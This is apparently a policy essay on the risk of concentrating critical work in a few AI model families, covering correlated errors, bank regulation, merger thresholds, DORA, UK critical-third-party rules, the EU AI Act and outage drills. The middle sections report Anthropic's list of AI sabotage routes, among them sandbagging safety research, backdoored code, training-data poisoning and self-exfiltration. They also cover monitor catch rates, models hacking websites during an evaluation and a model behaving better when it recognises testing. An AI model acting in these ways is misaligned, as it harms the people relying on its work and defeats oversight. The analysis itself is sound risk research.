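In a separate test, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some of the answers in training. A more serious problem is that forecasters' errors can be correlated even if nobody has made a mistake. If two people correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on each toss, so the correlation will be 1. These high figures therefore add less to the evidence than they seem to.

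Nagaraj and Lee analyze the risk when many financial institutions use AI agents built on the same model. In a simplified example of their point, 100 banks might each face a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because their model fails. The average total loss is $10 million a year whether they use separate models or share one. If separate models fail independently, five or more banks are hit together in roughly one year in 300. If the banks share a model, all 100 can be hit in one year in 100, losing $1 billion in total. Adding more banks that use the same model doesn't spread this risk.

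Nagaraj and Lee's monograph treats deliberate attacks differently from accidents because an attacker chooses the moment and the target, while accidents happen at random times. If one attack works against every bank that uses a model, the attacker gains more as more banks use it, but may not need more resources. Each bank also spends too little on prevention because it ignores the losses its failure would cause others. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system needs to limit its dependence on any single model in advance, since monitoring can't remove the shared risk.

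This is a good argument for watching control shares within finance, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. The paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and its authors, who work for the US Federal Reserve System, give only their own views. The evidence on correlated errors also complicates the paper's advice. If models from different companies share many weaknesses, ten banks with ten different models may be less diversified than they look.

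### Shared mistakes and shared aims

None of these studies shows that models from different companies would cooperate. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook may give the same wrong answer without having met. Models would need something more to share an aim, such as communication or training that gave them the same goal. Copies of OpenAI's models did work together in July 2026, but that is weak evidence of whether they would help a copy of Claude.

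A deliberate mistake could do more harm than an honest one, because a model with a harmful aim could put it where it would do the most damage. Honest mistakes occur wherever the models are weak, and most code doesn't protect anything very valuable. But an honest mistake shared by every model family could appear in thousands of places at once, and no rival could correct it.

Shared mistakes can also help a single family that has a harmful aim. If Claude planted a flaw that GPT and Gemini tend to overlook, a second opinion from either would give false reassurance, even without collusion. There would then be fewer independent checks than the number of rival companies suggests, though Claude's market share would still be a fair measure of how many models had the harmful aim.

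### Which positions does Anthropic worry about?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, discusses what could happen if powerful organisations such as AI developers and governments relied heavily on its models, for example to write a lot of critical code. A model might insert security holes or manipulate decisions in ways that made a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic gives priority to cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It considers eight routes to harm:

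- holding back effort across many safety research projects
- sabotaging particular safety research
- putting backdoors into code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company without authorisation
- sabotaging research at other large AI developers
- sabotaging decisions in major governments

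Most of these positions are inside an AI company, where a model could affect later models or the research meant to make them safe. None of the eight depends on a large share of the AI market. This fits the idea that a few positions matter most, especially those that involve checking. But holding back effort across many projects requires many small acts, so breadth plays some part too.

The list doesn't include payments or power grids. The report covers only a few kinds of catastrophe, so their omission isn't evidence that these functions are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about how its own staff use them.

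In February, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". It expected serious harm to be very unlikely if people closely reviewed a model's work, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood in the second case would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well the company monitored them, neither of which is about market share.

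Anthropic has since raised its ratings. In April, it described the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The ratings don't come with probabilities, so it is hard to say how large the increase was.

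Part of the August case resembles the arithmetic about 300 acts. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try several times before it caused a catastrophe inside the company, so monitors would have several chances to catch it. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1%, that falls to 10%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good the monitoring is and whether its failures are independent.

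The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would recognise a serious attempt among the milder misbehaviour it already tolerates. He also notes that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review it began after the events at OpenAI. This is a strong objection to any confident claim that monitors would catch one attempt in ten, though the lapse happened in an evaluation and Anthropic may watch its ordinary work more closely.

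METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found weaknesses in several parts of the reasoning, and some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had missed. METR also worried that the model may have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested.

METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence about open or clumsy sabotage, but much weaker evidence about sabotage that victims would take months to notice.

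The sabotage report also leaves out threats in which deliberate harm by people is central, as Anthropic explains in the introduction. Its low rating therefore applies to a model that acts on its own. It doesn't cover an insider who secretly alters a model, or a government that orders the company to do so, even though customers could lose just as much.

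## How much concentration is dangerous, and where could a limit be set?

Four model families could each do a quarter of all AI work across twenty functions of equal size. In a mixed world, each family does a quarter of the work in every function. In a specialised world, each family does all the work in five functions. For example, one does all the code review and another does all the payment checks.

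The HHI for all AI work is 4 × 25², or 2,500, in both worlds, so a regulator who had only that figure couldn't tell them apart. Within a single function, the HHI is 2,500 in the mixed world and 100², or 10,000, in the specialised one.

If one of the four families stops, the other three have to do a third more work in either world. In the mixed world their models already do every job, but in the specialised world five functions stop completely. The rivals may have enough computers to take over those functions but lack the credentials, approvals and experience.

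The mixed world is safer in some ways, but it is more likely to have a harmful family working on the power grid. Suppose each family has an independent 2% chance of having a hidden harmful aim. The chance that at least one such family works on the grid is then 7.8% in the mixed world, where all four families do, and 2% in the specialised world, where only one does. A harmful family in the mixed world would do only a quarter of the grid work, but that would be enough for some kinds of sabotage.

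A regulator could calculate the HHI for each function and average the results, but weighting the average by spending would again hide a chokepoint in a small function. If general work makes up 97% of spending and has an HHI of 2,500, and card authorisation makes up 3% and has an HHI of 9,050, the average is about 2,700, only slightly higher than for general work alone.

### Merger rules

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it raises a market's HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Before 2023 the thresholds were 200 and 2,500. The agencies also presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and gives the merged firm over 30% of the market, according to the law firm Cravath. The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the merger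 guidelines containing these tests remained in effect.

When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², which is 2*ab*. If two of the four families merged, it would rise by 2 × 25 × 25, or 1,250. Agencies that treated all AI work as one market would therefore presume the merger illegal in both worlds.

If the agencies treated each function as a separate market, these tests would catch the merger only in the mixed world. In the specialised world the two families don't compete in any function, so each function's HHI is 10,000 both before and after the merger. Yet the merged company would run ten of the twenty functions alone and could threaten to withdraw them all together. The agencies might use other guidelines against such a merger, but the example shows that measuring concentration separately in each function can miss this kind of leverage.

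Whether the AI market exceeds the 1,800 threshold also depends on the unit of measurement. The market is well above the threshold when measured by business spending on APIs, but below it when measured by requests on OpenRouter.

These thresholds also apply only to mergers, so a family that reached 95% of card authorisation by winning customers would never trigger them. And they are poor guides to leverage, because they exist mainly to protect competition. A supplier with 31% of a market may be able to raise prices after buying a rival, but its share is far below the roughly 90% that Fishman associates with a chokepoint.

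### A score for banks

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, scores large banks to identify those whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It uses five equally weighted categories: the bank's size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border activity. Scores are based on the bank's share of the total for a group of very large banks, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank whose average score reaches 130 must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

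In practice, this approach can give size much more weight than control of critical functions, though it looks like a sensible compromise between the two. The committee capped the substitutability score at 500 because the category had affected banks that dominated payments and custody (looking after other people's securities) more than the committee intended.

An imaginary bank that handles every payment in the group but is negligible in all other respects would score 3,333 in the substitutability category without the cap, because payments make up a third of that category. The cap reduces this to 500, and averaging over the five categories gives an overall score of 100, which is too low for the extra capital requirement to apply. A bank with 6.5% of the group's total exposures, the measure of size, would score 130 overall from size alone, which is enough.

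The example is extreme, since a real payments monopolist would have many links to other banks. Supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank. But a regulator who copied this method for AI could easily miss the payments family. It would be better to let a very high control share qualify a family by itself.

### Critical suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology companies that banks and insurers rely on. Article 31 tells regulators to consider four things:

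- how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services
- how important its customers are to the financial system
- how far they rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The article mentions market share as one possible reason a supplier is hard to replace. On this view, share matters because it affects customers' alternatives, which is close to the chokepoint answer. The article sets no percentage threshold.

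EU regulators have designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and IBM, and none of the eight is mainly an AI developer. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who’s Missing?* points out that some of the most disruptive incidents of the preceding eighteen months involved providers that weren't on the list. The list is still useful if regulators have prevented other incidents, as they may have, but the next serious failure could come from a company that isn't on it.

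Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The law requires the Treasury to consider how much essential activities depend on the services and how many and what types of firms use them, but it sets no numerical threshold either.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer. Google makes Gemini, but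 the Treasury designated it as a cloud provider, and the oversight covers only services that are systemic for finance, so it is unclear whether a bank's use of Gemini through Google Cloud would be covered.

Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as critical third parties as finance uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Their absence from the list so far may be reasonable, because most AI in British finance in 2024 did not use foundation models. It could also mean that regulators can't yet see which models are inside other suppliers' products.

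Designation would do little about some kinds of leverage. Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. These duties could shorten an accidental outage. But if Britain had designated Anthropic before June 2026, the company would still have had to obey the US order to suspend its models.

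### Users and uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act addresses size and criticality in separate provisions. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

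A popular program for summarising meetings might reach 10,000 businesses within weeks. If the model family that handles payments sold its services to fifty large banks, it would have only fifty business users, even though nearly everyone with a card relied on it.

Annex III takes the other approach and lists high-risk uses, whatever the provider's size. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That would cover a model that helped control a power grid. But the Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category. So payment checks and security monitoring, two of the most plausible chokepoints, could be outside the list.

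This is understandable, because the list mostly covers uses that could hurt people or violate their rights, and a fraud check protects people from theft. Most of the duties for listed uses don't apply until December 2027. Even then, a company could meet them while relying on one irreplaceable model. The Act suggests backup plans as a way to make a high-risk system robust, but it doesn't require a second supplier or limit any model family's share.

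### How much work could rivals take over?

A regulator setting a safe limit for an AI family would do better to start from how much work the other families could take over. None of these laws contains a number it could simply borrow.

Let *c* be the share of the family that stops, *g* the spare capacity of its rivals as a fraction of what they do now, and *e* the fraction of all the work that is too important to postpone. The rivals can do the essential work if (1 − *c*)(1 + *g*) is at least *e*. The largest share a family can have is therefore:

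c = 1 − e/(1 + g)

| Rivals' spare capacity | All work is essential | 80% is essential | 50% is essential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9% | 27% | 55% |
| 20% | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | 67% |

If the rivals could do 20% more than now and no work could wait, they could not replace a family that did more than 17% of the work. If half the work could wait, the limit would be 58%. The US government did something similar in 1981, when it cancelled flights so that fewer air traffic controllers could handle the rest.

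This is the best argument I can see for considering aggregate share. Computer chips can move between functions, so spare capacity is partly a property of the whole market, and the specialised world needs as much of it as the mixed one. The calculation assumes that someone gives hospitals priority over less urgent uses, such as making holiday videos. It also assumes that rivals can't use the stopped family's data centres, which might be too pessimistic if a government had withdrawn the model but left the data centres running.

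The formula covers only capacity, and leaves out the access and testing that a replacement also needs.

### Capping the total

A cap on aggregate share would limit how many copies one provider commands and how many services it could withdraw at once. It would also reduce the number of important functions a family performed without anyone knowing. But a 30% cap would still allow the specialised world, where each family does only 25% of the work but each function depends on a single family.

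A cap would also have to specify what is counted. Anthropic had 55% of business spending on APIs but 5.5% of the requests on OpenRouter. A 30% cap would force it to cut its share by almost half if the cap applied to spending, but would let its share grow more than fivefold if it applied to requests. A provider could respond to a cap on tokens by making its models less wordy, and to a cap on spending by cutting its prices, though lower prices might win it even more of the work.

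The cap could do the most harm in an emergency. If one of the four families stopped operating, the other three would each have a third of the remaining work. A strict 30% cap would then forbid them from taking over the stopped family's work when customers needed them to. A regulator would have to suspend the cap quickly, or apply it only to shares averaged over a year or so.

In ordinary times, the main drawback of a cap is that some customers have to use a model they like less. Suppose the cap moves 100 million tasks a year to a model that makes mistakes in 3% of them instead of 2%. That causes an extra million mistakes. Most would be trivial, but the policy might be hard to defend because its benefit would be invisible unless a withdrawal or an attempt at coercion happened.

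### Capping each listed function

A cap on control share would apply to the family that controls payments, and it would require moving far less work to other families, since a little diversification can greatly reduce leverage when a family's control is nearly complete. If no family could do more than half of any listed function, the specialised world would break the rule in twenty functions.

The list would miss the forgotten program that half a country's hospitals rely on. The result would also depend on how the list defines each function. Suppose that transfers between bank accounts make up 40% of "payments" and one family handles all of them. That family would be under a 50% cap on payments but over a 50% cap on transfers. Defining functions more narrowly would catch such cases, but it would also create hundreds of tiny functions in which any supplier looks like a monopolist.

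A market-wide cap may still leave individual customers without a fallback. If half the banks use only Claude to check payments and the other half use only GPT, neither family exceeds 50%. But if Claude stops working, half the banks have no payment checks, and OpenAI suddenly has twice as many banks to serve. Requiring each bank to keep a second supplier ready would help more, even if one family's market-wide control share stayed at 95%.

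Enforcing the cap would require data on which model is inside each supplier's product. Nobody has collected these data, and the model can't be identified from the supplier's name. Collecting them would probably cost much less than moving a lot of work between providers, and the data would be useful whichever limit a government chose.

### Switching the model off for a day

A regulator could require each operator of a critical function to show that it can replace its model within a set time, instead of limiting anyone's share. British financial firms already must do something similar for disruption in general. They must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario.

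*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending these rules to AI by ranking each use of a model on its criticality and substitutability. The most worrying uses are those in which a critical service has no other way to continue. Its example is a firm that replaces the fixed rules in its payment monitoring with a machine learning model. The firm can return to the old rules if it keeps them up to date, but if it has discarded them, the model belongs in the most dangerous tier, even if it is excellent.

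He also warns about fictional fallbacks, which exist in a document but lack the staff or skills to work. A company might plan to send customers to its call centre if its AI assistant failed, then dismiss most of the centre's staff to save money. The model's share of the work could be the same as when the plan was written, so a drill would reveal the problem but a cap on that share would not detect it.

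In a realistic drill, a regulator might tell a bank on an ordinary working morning to switch off its payments model. Observers would record how much of its usual work the bank was doing after an hour, a day and five days, and how much of that work was correct. The first drills could cover a tenth of payments to limit the harm to customers. Drills should come with little notice, since a bank with a month to prepare could hire temporary staff just for the drill.

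The permitted time should depend on how long people can do without the function. A day without it might be fine for reviewing routine software changes but disastrous for card payments.

Separate drills can be misleading. Suppose ten banks each pass by switching to the same rival, which has enough capacity for only three of them. They could not all switch on the same day. Regulators would need to run some drills for all ten together, or at least add up the capacity each bank had counted on.

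Drills do little against covert misuse. Shelby observes that a limit on outage length can't detect a model that keeps running but gets worse. He recommends also setting a minimum level of correctness and checking it with test cases whose answers are known. This should work well for a model that deteriorates by accident, but a model that was trying to hide something might recognise the test cases and behave properly on them.

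Banks might not keep a standby and run drills voluntarily. In the earlier example, the standby cuts the time the bank needs to replace its payments model from ninety days to five, which would save it $17 million if the model disappeared. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the expected saving is $340,000 a year, so the bank would sensibly refuse to pay $500,000 a year for the standby and the drills.

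But suppose the outage would also cost the bank's customers $300,000 a day. Ending it 85 days sooner would save them $25.5 million, or $510,000 a year on average. The total benefit is then $850,000 a year, well above the cost. A requirement is justified here because the bank would otherwise ignore most of the benefit. The case is weaker for a function whose failure hurts only the company that chose to rely on it.

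### What a second supplier can and can't do

The obvious way to pass such a drill is to keep another supplier ready. Form3, one of the companies the Treasury designated in November, runs its payment services across several cloud providers so that payments continue when one has a problem, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

Adding a second supplier can greatly reduce downtime if the two suppliers fail independently. Suppose each of two AI suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time. A customer with one supplier has no service for 3.65 days a year. A customer with both has no service for about 53 minutes a year if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a data centre they both use, the figure rises to roughly nine and a half hours. That is still much less than 3.65 days, but about eleven times as long as with independent failures.

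How well a second model protects against covert misuse depends on how the customer uses it. If the two models split the payments, a dishonest one can corrupt only half of them, but there are now two models, two companies and two sets of insiders that might be dishonest. If both models must approve every payment, neither can let a fraudulent one through alone, but either could still block legitimate payments, and the customer pays for every check twice. Errors that rival models share weaken this protection, because both may approve the same fraudulent payment.

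Adding more suppliers also loses some of the advantages of scale. Suppose a fraud-checking model needs 100 examples of a new trick before it can recognise it. If a single supplier handles all payments, its model can recognise the trick after 100 thefts. If ten suppliers handle a tenth each and don't share data, about 1,000 thefts occur before all their models can recognise it. With two suppliers, the number is 200. Each extra supplier also needs access to the bank's systems, which gives attackers another way in.

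These drawbacks suggest stopping at two or three suppliers for most functions. Sharing examples of fraud would recover some of the lost learning, but a false example would then mislead every model. A British bank that uses Claude and keeps GPT as a standby could switch models in a dispute with Anthropic, but it could lose both in a dispute with the US government because both suppliers are American.

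### Britain's estimate of the cost

The Financial Times reported that the British cabinet had asked the business and science department to estimate the economic damage if the United States blocked access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials also wanted to know the risk to cybersecurity, according to Fakti's summary of that report, *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The request followed the June order, and the department was expected to finish within weeks, according to the same summary. No result seems to be public.

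The cost to Britain would depend heavily on which American models it lost. As an invented example, suppose these models add £15 billion a year to British output, and the versions already on sale provide 80% of that benefit. Losing only the newest models would then cost £3 billion a year, or about £58 million a week. Losing all of them would cost about £290 million a week if everyone could immediately go back to working as they did before, and might cost far more if they couldn't. A single headline number would be of little use because the two losses differ fivefold.

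An official estimate that was too high could also increase American leverage, much as Germany's fears about losing Russian gas helped Russia. British officials could reduce this danger by asking a few departments to work without the newest models for a week and measuring what happened. The chief executive of a technology company says in an SC Media UK article that firms have rarely stress-tested their dependence on AI models, because until recently they had little reason to.

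Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. Because Americans lost Fable 5 too, the restriction hurt the United States more, which presumably made it less tempting to repeat. But this protection existed only because providers couldn't reliably check their users' nationality. If they learn to do so, Washington could cut off Britain with much less harm to itself.

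A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments put the loss of frontier AI on national risk registers and negotiate guarantees of access with each other, since commercial contracts would offer less protection. A company would have to obey a government order to withdraw access, so a guarantee from that government is worth more than one from the company. But it would be less reliable in a serious dispute between the two governments, when Britain would need it most.

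An industry taskforce wants the UK government to require fallbacks for public services that rely on hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare, according to ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*. Executives from Microsoft, Cisco and other companies that would profit from more British AI infrastructure back the taskforce, but the recommendation still seems sound.

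The British government's science advisers have proposed keeping access to the best foreign models while exploring a publicly governed British one, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. Such a model could be a useful standby without matching Claude or GPT. Suppose American model families did 95% of Britain's AI work, and the suppliers of the other 5% could double their output. If the American families withdrew completely, the remaining suppliers could do 10% of the original work. That might be enough for hospitals, payments and the power grid if those services had already tested the replacement and nobody else was using the computers.
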